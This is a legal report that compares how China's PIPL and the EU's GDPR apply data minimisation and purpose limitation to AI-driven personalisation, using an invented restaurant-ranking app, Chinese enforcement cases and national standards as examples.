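# Data minimisation in AI personalisation under China's Personal Information Protection Law, compared with the GDPR

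## The law, the rules beneath it and how personalisation uses data

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) is China's general statute on handling information about individuals. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, adopted it on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November 2021. It applies to both companies and state bodies. Its principles include data minimisation, which means that nobody may collect, use or keep more personal information than their purpose requires. Personalisation means using information about a person to choose the content, advertisements, prices or answers they receive. Data minimisation is in tension with personalisation because developers of personalised services generally expect more data to produce better results.

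The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Like the PIPL, it requires every use of personal data to have a legal ground and a stated purpose, and to involve no more data than that purpose needs. The drafters of the PIPL used the GDPR as a reference, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* (2021), and many of the definitions are close. One large difference is that the GDPR lets a company process data without consent for its "legitimate interests", provided that the interests of the person concerned do not outweigh them. The PIPL has no such ground, so a commercial service in China mostly has to rely on consent or on showing that it needs the information to perform a contract. The EU is trying to streamline the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, as the journal's editor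 wrote in the issue that carried Luo (2026), *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*.

### Whom the law covers, and what personal information is

The PIPL applies to the handling of personal information inside China, meaning the mainland without Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan (Linklaters, *Data Protected PRC*, 2026). Article 3 also covers a foreign service if it handles information about people inside China to offer them products or services, or to analyse or assess what they do (Creemers and Webster's English translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). These rules apply regardless of nationality. A booking site in Singapore that takes reservations from users in Shanghai meets the first condition. An analytics firm in California that profiles phone users in Shanghai meets the second, even if it sells nothing there. Article 53 requires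 both to set up a dedicated entity or appoint a representative in China.

Article 3 also lets later laws or State Council regulations add further cases to which the PIPL applies. The Future of Privacy Forum finds no direct equivalent to this clause in the GDPR. Article 72 exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs, much as the GDPR does, so someone who keeps a private list of friends' favourite restaurants has no duties under the PIPL.

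Article 4 defines personal information as any recorded information related to an identified or identifiable natural person. The information need not include a name. Bird & Bird's *China Data Protection and Cybersecurity* summarises a 2025 draft guide to the definition from TC260, the committee that writes China's data-security standards. Under the draft, information is "related" to a person if its content, purpose or result involves that person, and a person is identifiable if someone could tell them apart from everyone else in a group. An advertising identifier that belongs to one phone would normally pass both tests, and so would the label "likes spicy food" attached to one account.

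The law distinguishes de-identification from anonymisation, and only anonymised information falls outside it. Article 73 defines de-identification as processing after which nobody can identify a specific person without additional information. A company might, for example, replace account names with codes but keep the list that matches codes to names. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation, and European regulators likewise treat the result as personal data in January 2025 guidelines that Deloitte summarises. Anonymisation must make it impossible to distinguish specific people or restore the original information. A companion draft from TC260 breaks this into three conditions: nobody can single a person out, link records about the same person, or infer facts about them. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun point out in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026 Comparisons* (2026) that even when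 a company anonymises data, it must have collected the original data lawfully.

The PIPL's main duties fall on the handler, which is whoever independently decides why and how to handle personal information. The GDPR calls this role the "controller". The terms can confuse English readers because the official translation, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), calls the handler a "processor". Under the GDPR, a "processor" is a contractor that works on a controller's instructions. The PIPL calls such a contractor the entrusted party.

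### Which rules bind

The PIPL contains little technical detail. Luo describes the duties of app operators as spread over the PIPL, the Cybersecurity Law, sector rules, national standards and regulators' guidance. These texts differ in legal force, and the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the order of rank. Laws, which the Congress and its Standing Committee pass, rank below the Constitution. They are followed by administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and then by the rules of individual departments. Provinces and some cities also make local regulations, which rank below those of the State Council; Shenzhen and Shanghai both have their own on data.

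The three most important laws are the PIPL, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 June 2017 and amended with effect from 1 January 2026, covers network security and has some provisions on personal information. The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, covers data of every kind, especially data that bears on national security. The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, add detail to all three laws. For example, they require an online service to show users, in one easily found place, a list of the third parties that receive their data.

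Departmental rules are also binding, and a breach can lead directly to a penalty. But under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies unless a law or a State Council measure gives it grounds to do so. For personal information, much of that legal basis comes from Article 62 of the PIPL, which tasks the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) with coordinating more concrete rules and standards. The CAC is the lead regulator, but it shares the work with the market regulator and two ministries, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. China has no independent data protection authority like those in Europe.

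Several of the newer rules grade duties by the number of people whose information a handler holds:

- Below 100,000 people, simplified rules from the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security have applied since 1 September 2026. They lighten the duties on notices, consent, audits and impact assessments, according to the official announcement in 华侨网's *国家网信办、公安部联合公布《小型个人信息处理者个人信息保护简化措施规定》* (2026).
- From one million people, the handler must appoint a person in charge of personal information protection and report that person's details to the local CAC office.
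- Above ten million, the CAC's measures on compliance audits, in force since 1 May 2025, require an audit at least once every two years.

Departments also issue texts in less formal ways than the signed order that the Legislation Law prescribes for their rules. For example, the CAC and two other departments issued the Rules on Pricing Conduct of Internet Platforms, which relate to personalisation, by joint notice on 9 December 2025. The rules took effect on 10 April 2026, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a list of new legislation.

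Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must follow mandatory national standards, while the state only "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones, which carry the code GB/T. The standards on personal information that come up most often are recommended ones. GB/T 35273, the Personal Information Security Specification, dates from 2017 and was last revised in 2020. GB/T 45574-2025, on sensitive information (the kinds that can easily harm people if leaked or misused), took effect on 1 November 2025.

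Companies have reason to follow these national standards even though they are only recommended. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New National Standard on Security Requirements for Sensitive Personal Information* (2025) warns that regulators may rely on the sensitive-information standard in inspections, and Li and Zhou's *China proposes significant amendments to the national standard on personal information protection* (2026) describes GB/T 35273 as a benchmark that both businesses and regulators use. Departing from it does not in itself break the law, but the PIPL leaves words like "necessary" open to interpretation, and an inspector will probably use the standard to decide what was necessary. Under Articles 27 and 36 of the Standardization Law, a company that publicly announces that it follows a standard must also meet it, and bears civil liability if it does not.

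TC260's practice guides rank lower still. A 2025 guide covers services that let diners order by scanning a code. It limits collection to the order, the payment and the user's platform ID, and rules out forcing diners to give a phone number or location. Operators can't be fined for breaching the guide itself, but it is one of the clearest statements of what data the standards committee thinks a restaurant needs.

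Three drafts were pending in 2026. They are not binding, but they show where regulators are heading. On 10 January the CAC published draft provisions on how internet apps collect and use personal information. According to Conventus Law (2026), these would cover mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), app stores, devices and software development kits (SDKs), the third-party code that developers build into their apps. After the consultation closed on 9 February, Digital Policy Alert (2026) still listed the draft as in process. On 17 June TC260 released a draft revision of GB/T 35273. Among other changes, it would align the standard's core definitions, which predate the PIPL, with the law. In August the CAC proposed that handlers with more than ten million people's data register with it and set up an oversight committee of at least seven members, most of them outsiders. The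 committee would supervise automated decision-making, among other matters, according to China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI Processors* (2026).

Campaign notices, by contrast, apply existing rules to named companies. On 2 April 2026 the CAC and the two ministries launched that year's campaign on personal information. In September the CAC named 30 apps in a notice that 求是网's *中央网信办通报30款App个人信息收集使用问题* (2026) reproduces. Six had published no rules on collection, four forced users to grant unnecessary permissions or requested them too often, nine had not fully and accurately listed what they collected, and eleven offered no working way to delete an account. The notice cites as its basis the Cybersecurity Law, the PIPL, the State Council's network data regulations and a method for identifying unlawful collection by apps. The operators had 15 working days to fix the problems and report back.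 The notice creates no new duties for other companies, but it is good evidence of how the CAC interprets existing ones.

### A restaurant app and how it ranks

This report uses an invented restaurant app as its test case throughout. The app delivers meals, lets users search for nearby restaurants, ranks those restaurants for each user, and shows advertisements. To do so, it holds the user's position, past orders, searches, device data such as the phone model and advertising identifier, and, if the user allows it, the phone's contact list.

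The functions differ considerably in the data they use. Delivery uses an order, an address and a way to reach the customer. A nearby search uses one position at the moment of the search. The ranking uses that position as well as months of orders and searches. Advertising reuses the inferences made for the ranking and links them to the advertising identifier, so that advertisers can recognise the same phone in other apps. The contact list lets the ranking favour places where a user's friends have eaten, but it also includes information about people who may never have installed the app.

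A cloud firm that rents storage to the operator and only follows its instructions is an entrusted party. But if the supplier of the app's map SDK also uses the positions to improve its own products, it is deciding on a purpose of its own and becomes a handler too. Under Article 23, the operator must then tell users about the transfer and obtain their separate consent, apart from their agreement to the general privacy policy.

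The ranking itself works as a loop. Real systems vary and are far more elaborate, but the steps are broadly these.

**Collecting.** A user opens the app outside her office at ten past twelve. The phone sends the operator's server her account number, her coordinates, the time and the phone model. The server adds its records of her past year of orders, her searches and the restaurants she viewed without ordering from.

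**Inferring.** A program turns this behaviour into profile tags such as "likes Sichuan food", "orders for two at weekends" or "new parent". Many systems also represent each user as a long row of numbers that serves the same purpose but that no human can read. Both the tags and the numbers are guesses, but they are still information related to an identifiable person, even though she never supplied them.

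**Ranking.** The server selects the restaurants that are open and close enough, perhaps 300. A statistical model then estimates the chance that the user will order from each one. Suppose that, using only her location and the time, the model gives a noodle shop 4% and a Sichuan restaurant 3%, so the noodle shop ranks first. Adding her order history raises the Sichuan restaurant to 9% and puts it first. The operator may also include other factors, such as delivery time or what a restaurant pays for promotion.

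**Logging.** The app records which places it showed, in what order, and whether she tapped, ordered from or scrolled past each one. Scrolling past also counts as evidence of her preferences. This log is new personal information that exists only because the service ranked places for her.

**Retraining.** The operator periodically adjusts the model on millions of these logs so that its estimates better match what users did. The next day's ranking uses the adjusted model, and the cycle repeats.

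The phone supplies some personal information, the inference step creates more, and the log adds to it whenever the app is open. Under Article 4, "handling" includes collection, storage, use, processing, transmission and deletion, so the PIPL applies to every step of the loop, not only to the phone's permission request. The inference and ranking steps together also match Article 73's description of automated decision-making, in which a program analyses or assesses a person's behaviour, habits or interests and makes a decision on that basis.

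An operator has the best chance of leaving the law's scope at the retraining step, by anonymising the logs first, but the standard is high. If the operator replaces account numbers with codes but keeps each user's orders together under one code, anyone with the file can still link the records and single out the person behind them, so under TC260's draft conditions the logs are de-identified at most. Counts of how many people in a district ordered noodles at lunchtime could qualify as anonymised if the groups are large enough, but the model would learn much less from them about any one user's taste.

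## Purpose limitation: is "personalisation" a clear enough purpose?

Purpose limitation means that a handler may use personal information only for a clear, stated purpose and for what is directly related to it. Data minimisation depends on this rule, because nobody can judge how much data is necessary without knowing what it is for. The restaurant app needs a customer's address to deliver her meal, but not to show her which noodle shops are popular across the city. If the operator states its purpose only as "personalisation", it is much harder to tell which data the app does not need.

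### What Article 6 requires

The first paragraph of Article 6 of the PIPL requires all handling of personal information to have a "clear and reasonable" purpose, in Creemers and Webster's translation, and to be directly related to that purpose. The handler must also choose the method that affects individuals least.

The PIPL does not define "clear" or "reasonable", but the first concerns how the handler words the purpose and the second concerns its content. For example, a restaurant app could state clearly that it collects home addresses "to sell to debt collectors", but few people would consider that purpose reasonable. Processing must also be directly related to the purpose. This applies to storage and use as well as collection, so an operator that lawfully holds a year of orders must still meet the requirement each time it uses them. For sensitive information, Article 28 also requires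 a "specific" purpose, a real need and strict protection.

Article 17 requires the handler to tell people who it is, why and how it will handle their information, which categories it will handle and how long it will keep them. It must do this truthfully, accurately and fully before handling begins. It may use published rules, usually a privacy policy, if people can easily read and save them. The handler need not give notice where the law requires confidentiality, and in an emergency it may give notice afterwards. Users and inspectors can therefore normally compare what the handler does with a written purpose.

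When any of these details changes, the handler must notify people again. If it relied on consent, Article 14 also requires new consent whenever the purpose, the handling method or the categories of information change, because consent counts only if people give it with full knowledge, and they can't have known about a use that the handler had not yet announced. If users have agreed that the restaurant app may rank places by their past orders, the operator must ask again before using those orders to decide who gets discount coupons (a new purpose) or adding the contact list to the ranking (a new category). It is less clear what counts as a new method, because the article sets no threshold. Merging the orders with records from a sister app probably does, but routine retraining of the model probably doesn't.

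Article 14 does not apply where the handler relied on a contract instead of consent. However, the new purpose still needs its own legal ground under Article 13, and a meal delivery contract supports only the processing required to deliver the meal.

Similar limits apply when the data moves to another company. A separate handler that receives the data must get new consent before changing the purpose. An entrusted party must keep to the purposes in its agreement, and a company that takes over the data in a merger must notify people of any change.

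### How specific a purpose must be

The GDPR's counterpart is Article 5(1)(b), which requires "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) describes how European regulators have interpreted "specified". The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities before the GDPR, considered "improving user experience" and "for advertising" generally too vague. In 2014 the Dutch authority issued a cease-and-desist order against Google, partly because "the provision of the Google service" was not a specific enough purpose.

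Chinese regulators' 2019 method for identifying unlawful collection by apps treats it as a violation to force users to consent to data collection merely to improve service quality or user experience, or to push targeted information. This limits how operators can obtain consent, but it doesn't establish that such purposes are unclear.

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) asks whether personalisation can be a purpose under the GDPR at all. One difficulty is that a service can often work without personalisation. Biega and Finck point out that a search engine can match the words of a query to web pages, and a film service can recommend whatever sells the most cinema tickets. The restaurant app could likewise rank places by distance and total orders. It uses a customer's own history to improve the ranking, so its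 stated purpose should specify what it is improving.

Some possible wordings for the app show how much depends on this:

| Stated purpose | What an inspector could rule out |
|---|---|
| "To improve your experience" | Almost nothing |
| "To personalise the app" | Very little, since this could cover ranking, advertisements and prices |
| "To rank nearby restaurants by how likely you are to order from them" | Data used only for advertising or pricing |
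| The same, with a measure of how good the ranking must be | Also any data that the ranking can do without and still meet the measure |

Biega and colleagues propose the last approach, which is to tie the purpose to a measure of performance and then look for the least data that keeps performance within a chosen margin of what the full data would achieve. Suppose the restaurant a customer picks appears in the app's top five suggestions 62% of the time when the app uses three months of orders, and 62.5% of the time when it uses three years. If the operator's stated goal is to be within one percentage point of the best result, three months is enough. If the operator has set no goal, it can argue that the extra half point justifies using three years.

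Neither the PIPL nor the GDPR requires a numerical target, and choosing one is difficult. Biega and Finck note that different measures often disagree, that clicks only approximate satisfaction, and that an average improvement may not benefit the person whose data the service collected. A more realistic minimum is therefore to require the operator to name the function. "Personalisation" alone should not meet this minimum, but "ranking nearby restaurants using your past orders" should. The narrower wording excludes entire categories of data, although it doesn't determine how many months of orders the operator may use.

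### Can a handler define its way out?

Biega and Finck's more basic objection is that purpose specification becomes an exercise in "skilled legal drafting" if precise wording is enough. A video service that wrote "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely pass. They also cite a Belgian school that sent parents an email in which they could all see each other's addresses. In 2021 the Belgian authority found a breach, because informing parents did not require sharing their addresses. Biega and Finck wonder whether the email would have been lawful if the school had added "networking between parents" to its purposes.

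Applied to the PIPL, the argument goes like this:

1. The law limits data to what the handler's purpose needs.
2. The handler chooses the purpose.
3. It may choose any purpose that it can state clearly, such as "to predict as accurately as possible what each user will want to eat".
4. Almost every additional fact about a person makes that prediction slightly more accurate.
5. Almost every fact is therefore necessary, and the limit excludes almost nothing.

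The word "reasonable" is the most direct reply, because it requires more than clear wording. The GDPR's nearest equivalent is "legitimate", which Biega and Finck interpret mainly as compliance with other laws. "Reasonable" appears to go further and would let a regulator ask whether a lunch app is justified in pursuing the most accurate prediction possible. But the PIPL gives no criteria for reasonableness, which weakens this reply. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) reproduces a CAC notice, published on 15 September 2026, of ten enforcement cases, none of which was decided on the ground that a purpose was unreasonable.

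Requiring data to be directly related to the purpose helps limit collection when the purpose is narrow. Biega and colleagues give the example of an online shop that asks for a date of birth to recommend products. The date is unlikely to be relevant unless the recommendations are astrological. But when the purpose is prediction, any data that correlates with the outcome can seem directly related to it. If people with low phone batteries order faster food, the operator of a food-ordering app could defend collecting battery levels.

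Under the duty to use the least intrusive method, data can be useful for a purpose without being necessary for it. The CAC's notice includes a running app from Zhejiang that would not let users start a run unless they granted location, phone, storage and other permissions all at once. The operator said this was for "preventing cheating". The regulators did not dispute that aim, but they found that the operator had other ways to achieve it and had therefore collected unnecessary information. They ordered it to make corrections and gave it a warning. Stating a purpose therefore doesn't settle what is necessary, but an operator that has written "as accurately as possible" into its purpose can still reply that no less intrusive method is equally accurate.

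The objection therefore fails for ordinary purposes like preventing cheating or ranking restaurants, but it is a serious one for purposes that aim to maximise something, because more data nearly always helps with that. Regulators could reject such purposes as unreasonable, and unless they do, the other two replies are weak. Having to publish the purpose probably deters companies only a little, since Biega and Finck cite broad evidence that people do not understand how companies use their data.

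### New uses for old data

The GDPR also restricts what a controller does with data after collecting it. Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing must not be incompatible with the original purposes. Article 6(4) explains how to judge this when neither consent nor a specific law supports the new use. The controller must consider, among other things:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
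- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, including whether it belongs to a specially protected category
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

According to recital 50 of the GDPR, a controller needs no separate legal ground for a new use that is compatible with the original purpose. Biega and Finck describe an outdoor shop that collected ratings to recommend hiking gear and later began selling hiking clothes. If tastes in gear and clothes are related, the shop could argue that using the ratings to recommend clothes is compatible. They consider the compatibility requirement a much stronger practical limit than purpose specification, because a controller can't redraft its original purpose afterwards.

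The GDPR also presumes that further processing for scientific research or statistics is compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. Biega and Finck think that training a general model on many users' data might count as statistics, but applying the model to one person would not. The distinction is less clear in some recommender systems, where the data used to train the model is also used to produce each user's results.

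The PIPL has no general compatibility test and no presumption that statistical uses are compatible. A use directly related to the stated purpose may fall within it, but a new purpose needs a ground under Article 13, often consent. Article 27 makes a limited exception for information that is already public, which a handler may use within a reasonable scope unless the person clearly refuses. The 2020 version of GB/T 35273, a non-binding standard, is a little more flexible because it allows uses with a "direct or reasonable" connection to the purpose announced at collection.

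The PIPL is stricter than the GDPR on modest, related changes of purpose because it has no compatibility test. In China, the outdoor shop would probably need new consent before it used the gear ratings for clothes, unless its original notice covered both uses. The difference is smaller where a European company originally relied on consent, because GDPR consent also covers only specific purposes.

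The GDPR can be stricter when the new use is remote from the old one. An incompatible use generally needs consent or a law that permits it, so the controller can't rely instead on grounds such as a contract or its legitimate interests. Under the PIPL, a handler that can show a new contractual need may go ahead after giving notice, without proving that the new purpose is compatible with the old. European regulators also have a longer record of penalising breaches of purpose limitation. In 2020, for example, the Spanish authority fined a bank that had kept processing a customer's data for sixteen years after the relationship ended.

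### Reusing delivery addresses for advertising

Suppose the restaurant app collected home addresses to deliver orders, relying on its contract with each customer as the legal basis. A supermarket chain now offers to pay for advertisements aimed at people in expensive housing compounds, and the operator wants to identify them by their delivery addresses.

Estimating the arrival time of an order, or sending a replacement for a missing dish, would be directly related to delivery. Advertising isn't, because the meal can be delivered without it. The contract doesn't require advertising either. The operator must therefore tell customers about the new purpose and obtain their consent. If it passes addresses to the supermarket for the supermarket's own use, Article 23 requires separate consent.

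The operator could instead have written "to deliver orders and show relevant advertisements" in its privacy policy from the start. That would avoid a change of purpose, but each purpose would still need its own legal ground, and the contract would cover only delivery.

Under the GDPR, most of the Article 6(4) factors weigh against using delivery addresses for advertising. Delivery has little connection to advertising, customers gave their addresses to receive food, and the operator would be using where they live to guess how wealthy they are. Targeting whole districts and keeping the addresses in-house would help the operator's case, but probably not enough. In a similar example, Biega and Finck conclude that a company that holds an address for billing can't use it for location-based recommendations.

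The two laws are more likely to differ over a smaller change, such as using the district of a customer's past deliveries to tell her that a new restaurant has opened there. An EU operator could fairly argue that this use is compatible with the original purpose, but a Chinese operator should ask her first unless its notice already covers such messages.

### Facial data in a Chongqing property office

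Another case in the CAC's notice concerns a property company in Chongqing. It had installed more than ten image-capturing devices in its offices and had collected and stored over 5,000 records of customers' faces. It used them to identify customers and to match them with estate agents and others for marketing. The company had not told customers truthfully, accurately and fully why and how it was collecting the data, and had not obtained their separate consent. The local cyberspace office ordered the company to make corrections, warned it and fined it.

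*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026), a commentary on the notice, describes this as the first publicly reported case its author has seen that directly involves Article 26. That article permits cameras and identification equipment in public venues only where public security requires them. It also requires clear signs and forbids any other use of the images without separate consent. Because the law itself fixes the purpose, a company can't avoid the limit by stating a broader purpose.

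The CAC did not cite Article 26, however. It referred to the PIPL and the network data regulations as a whole and described the site as office premises, which may or may not be a public venue. The outcome would probably have been the same in both cases. Facial data used to identify people is biometric information, which is sensitive under Article 28, so Article 29 requires separate consent in any location. The failure to give proper notice also breached Article 17. The published facts do not show that the company first installed the cameras for security and only later turned to marketing, so the case illustrates the problem of undisclosed purposes better than that of purposes that expand over time.

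The CAC did not publish the amount of the fine, but a similar case suggests it may have been small. MLex's *Illegal facial data collection results in fine for business* (June 2025) reported that a property firm in Chongqing's Dadukou district, which had also collected facial data for marketing, was fined 10,000 yuan (about $1,390).

Separate measures on facial recognition have applied since June 2025. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, points out a loophole in the summary to its translation, *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*. The loophole appears to leave research, development and the training of AI models unrestricted. The PIPL outranks those measures, so a property company that wanted to train a model on its customers' faces would still have to name that purpose and obtain separate consent for it.

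## Minimum scope: how much data, how often and for how long

Once a handler has a clear purpose, data minimisation limits how it may pursue it. Besides requiring the least intrusive method, Article 6 of the PIPL limits collection to "the smallest scope" that achieves the purpose, in Creemers and Webster's translation. Article 19 requires the shortest retention period that the purpose allows, unless another law or regulation sets a different one. Article 47 requires the handler to delete information once it has achieved the purpose. Regulators have turned the limit on collection into a checklist, but they have left most of the rest to case-by-case judgement.

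### Four limits that an app can break separately

The restaurant app could breach any one of these limits while respecting the others:

| Limit | How the app breaks it | What it still does correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Least impact (Article 6) | It sends a user's position to its map contractor with her account number attached, although a random code would work as well | It takes one position per search, and both companies delete it the same day |
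| Smallest scope (Article 6) | It asks for her date of birth, which neither delivery nor ranking needs | It encrypts the date and deletes it within a day |
| Shortest retention (Article 19) | It sets a five-year retention period for door codes, which couriers need only until they have delivered | It collects codes only for deliveries that need them, and no code is yet overdue for deletion |
| Deletion (Article 47) | It sets a suitable period of one day, but its deletion program fails and the codes stay on the server for a year | It collected the right data and announced the right period |

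Articles 19 and 47 overlap, because a retention period that is too long soon leaves the handler with data it no longer needs. But Article 19 applies as soon as the handler sets the period. An inspector who read the privacy policy could object to a five-year retention period for door codes on the day the app launched.

Article 6 of the PIPL does not mention how often data is collected, but it makes sense to treat frequency as part of the scope of collection. An app can find nearby restaurants from a single position. If it reads the position every ten seconds while a user browses for five minutes, it collects 30 positions for the same search. Its privacy policy would list "location" in both cases.

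Retention is harder to check because the PIPL sets no periods in days or years. CBL Translations' *Compliant Personal Information Retention and Deletion* advises companies to draw up a table with a justified period for each type of data. It suggests that an online shop keep orders and contracts for as long as disputes are possible, but not use them for marketing analytics or advertising. The same record can therefore have different retention periods for different uses. If three months of orders are enough for the restaurant app's ranking, the operator should remove older orders from the ranking data even if it keeps them for disputes.

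Under Article 47, a handler must also delete information when:

- the purpose has become impossible to achieve, or no longer needs the information
- the handler stops providing the service, or the retention period expires
- the person withdraws consent
- the handling broke the law or an agreement

The handler must carry out this deletion on its own initiative, and people can request it if the handler doesn't. If a statutory retention period is still running, or deletion is technically difficult, the handler may only store the information and keep it secure. CBL Translations describes one round of enforcement in which 78 apps were ordered to fix problems with account deletion. The deletion feature did not work in 39 of them, and another 26 had no such feature.

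Deleting a user's orders does not remove what the ranking model has already learned from them. Under Article 15, withdrawing consent does not make earlier handling unlawful, so the past training remains lawful. It is less clear whether the model's parameters still count as the user's personal information. If they do, the exception for technical difficulty would only let the operator store the model, not use it. The safest approach is to leave the user's data out of the next retraining and then discard the old model.

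### The 2021 list of necessary information

In March 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other departments issued the *Provisions on the Scope of Necessary Personal Information* (2021, English version), which list the information that 39 common types of app need. The provisions took effect on 1 May 2021, six months before the PIPL, and rely on the Cybersecurity Law's requirement that collection be necessary. TC260 had tried a similar approach in June 2019 with a non-mandatory document on 16 app functions (Conventus Law, 2019).

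For each type of app, the list names a basic function and the information without which that function cannot work:

| App type | Basic function | Necessary information |
|---|---|---|
| Map navigation | Positioning and navigation | Location, starting point and destination |
| Ride-hailing | Booking cars and calling taxis | Phone number; starting point, destination, location and track of the passenger; payment details for booked cars |
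| Food delivery | Buying food and having it delivered | Phone number; recipient's name, address and phone number; payment details |
| News | Browsing and searching news | None |
| Short video | Searching for and playing short videos | None |

Thirteen types of app on the list need no personal information for their basic function. They are news, short video, women's health, live streaming, online audio and video, sports and fitness, browsers, keyboards, security tools, e-books, photo editing, app stores, and utilities such as calendars and calculators. Several of these commonly personalise heavily. For example, the list defines the basic function of a short-video app as search and playback, although many people use such apps mainly for the algorithmic feed.

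An app may still ask for information that is not on its list, but it may not deny the basic function to users who refuse. An inspector can easily test this by installing a short-video app, declining every request and seeing whether a video plays. The list covers only consumers, so it doesn't limit what a delivery platform collects from its couriers.

Information can be listed as "necessary" even if an app could technically work without it. The list includes the registered user's phone number for 24 of the 26 app types that need some information, including email, online games and online classes. A mailbox can work without a phone number, so the list seems to reflect choices about how people should register as well as what the software needs.

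The list also specifies only categories of data. It allows a ride-hailing app to require a passenger's location track, but does not limit how often the app may record her location or how long it may keep the record.

### Basic and extended functions

The recommended national standard GB/T 41391-2022, which took effect on 1 November 2022, builds on the list. Code of China's *GB/T 41391-2022 Information security technology* (2022), a partial English version, defines a basic business function as one that serves users' main purposes. Every other function is an extended one.

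To classify an app's functions, the operator first identifies the main service that people use the app for. If that service is on the 2021 list, the list determines the basic function. Otherwise, the operator determines the basic function from users' main purpose. Other services in the same app are extended functions, such as shopping in a map app. Functions that third parties or affiliates provide are usually extended functions too.

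The standard adds two rules that matter for personalisation. Functions whose only purpose is to improve service quality or user experience, send targeted information or develop new products count as extended functions. If a basic function can be provided in several ways, those that affect users' rights more also count as extended, such as face recognition as an alternative to a password.

The classification determines which data an operator may require. 段, 蔡 and 胡 (2022), in *《信息安全技术 移动互联网应用程序（App）收集个人信息基本要求》要点解析*, a law firm's commentary, explain that the standard divides information into three groups:

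- **Necessary information** is what the basic function cannot work without.
- **Relevant but unnecessary information** has a connection to the service, but users can choose whether to provide it. It includes everything that extended functions collect.
- **Irrelevant information** has no effect on the working or quality of any function. The app should neither collect it nor ask for consent to do so.

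Under the standard, a navigation app should use a journey's track only to guide that journey, then promptly delete or anonymise it. For profiling and targeted content, operators should identify phones by codes that users can reset, such as an advertising identifier, and should not link these codes to permanent hardware numbers. This applies the least-impact rule because it lets users break the connection with their past behaviour.

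### If personalised ranking is only an extended function

The restaurant app's ranking appears to be an extended function. Its main service is food delivery, for which the 2021 list does not require past orders or the phone's location. The standard also counts search results as "targeted push" if an algorithm selects them using someone's interests or purchases.

The standard treats the ranking as an extended function, because the app can also help people find a meal by a less intrusive method, sorting restaurants by distance from the delivery address. This applies even though the operator could reasonably argue that the ranking does more than target information, because it helps people do what they opened the app to do.

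A year of orders is not necessary information, even if personalised ranking can't work without it, because necessity depends on what the operator needs to deliver the order. This partly answers the objection that a handler can justify almost any collection by aiming for personalisation that is "as accurate as possible". The operator can still pursue that aim with users who agree, but it can't refuse orders from users who don't.

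The operator therefore has to maintain a version of the app that works without the ranking. 段 and colleagues expect apps to need "basic" or "browsing" modes for people who decline the privacy policy. These should take little extra work for the restaurant app, since it already needs a way to rank places for new customers.

Turning off the ranking would only stop the operator from using past orders to predict what the customer wants. The operator could still hold those orders, which it needs for refunds and disputes. An outsider would find it difficult to verify that it had stopped making the predictions, because the same records may be in the same database either way.

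For users who do turn the ranking on, the standard is much less helpful because it excludes only information that has no effect on the quality of any function. If battery level makes the ranking slightly more accurate, the operator can call it relevant. Article 6 still requires the smallest scope for that purpose, but neither the standard nor the list specifies how many months of orders the operator may collect or how much the ranking must improve to justify collecting more.

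### The draft app rules of January 2026

The CAC's draft rules of 10 January 2026 would shift the focus from the type of app to the function a person is using. According to Conventus Law, an app could seek consent only for the information needed for the functions a user chooses. It could request phone permissions only when the user activates the relevant function, and would have to stop using them when the user no longer needs that function. *Draft proposes apps get clear consent for data usage* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the app would also have to explain the purpose when it makes the request.

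In the restaurant app, for example, a user who types in her address would see no permission requests. If she taps "nearby", the app could ask for her location and read it once. If she searches by voice, it could ask for the microphone but would have to stop using it when she finishes speaking.

The app would probably have to drop the feature that favours places where her friends have eaten, at least in its current form. The draft bars apps from reading contacts to collect other people's information unless this is genuinely necessary for functions such as communication, adding friends or backing up data, and ranking restaurants is not much like any of these.

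The draft would also require phone systems to offer finer choices when an app asks for a permission, for example by time, frequency or precision. Lusheng Law Firm's *New Regulations On Personal Information Collection And Use By Internet Applications* (2026) reports that app operators would have to review the SDKs they embed, and app stores would have to review the apps they distribute. Apps would also have to let users turn off personalised recommendations. When a user asks to close an account, the operator would have 15 working days to close it and delete or anonymise the user's information, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise.

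These permission rules would cover only part of the data used for personalisation. A phone can block an app's access to the microphone or location, but the app needs no permission to record which restaurants a user taps or scrolls past. The draft's limit on consent would still apply to these logs, but users and inspectors could not see the collection on a permission screen. Ending a permission stops only new collection. The operator's duty to delete data it already holds comes mainly from Articles 19 and 47 of the PIPL.

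Digital Policy Alert lists no final version of the rules, and the CAC's September notice on 30 apps did not cite them, which suggests they were not yet in force.

### The GDPR and Schrems v Meta

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of processing. Article 5(1)(e) sets a separate principle for storage. The EU has no equivalent of the 39-type list. The European Commission makes each controller responsible for assessing how much data it needs, and Thomas Helbing's *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)* notes that data minimisation sets no absolute limit on volume.

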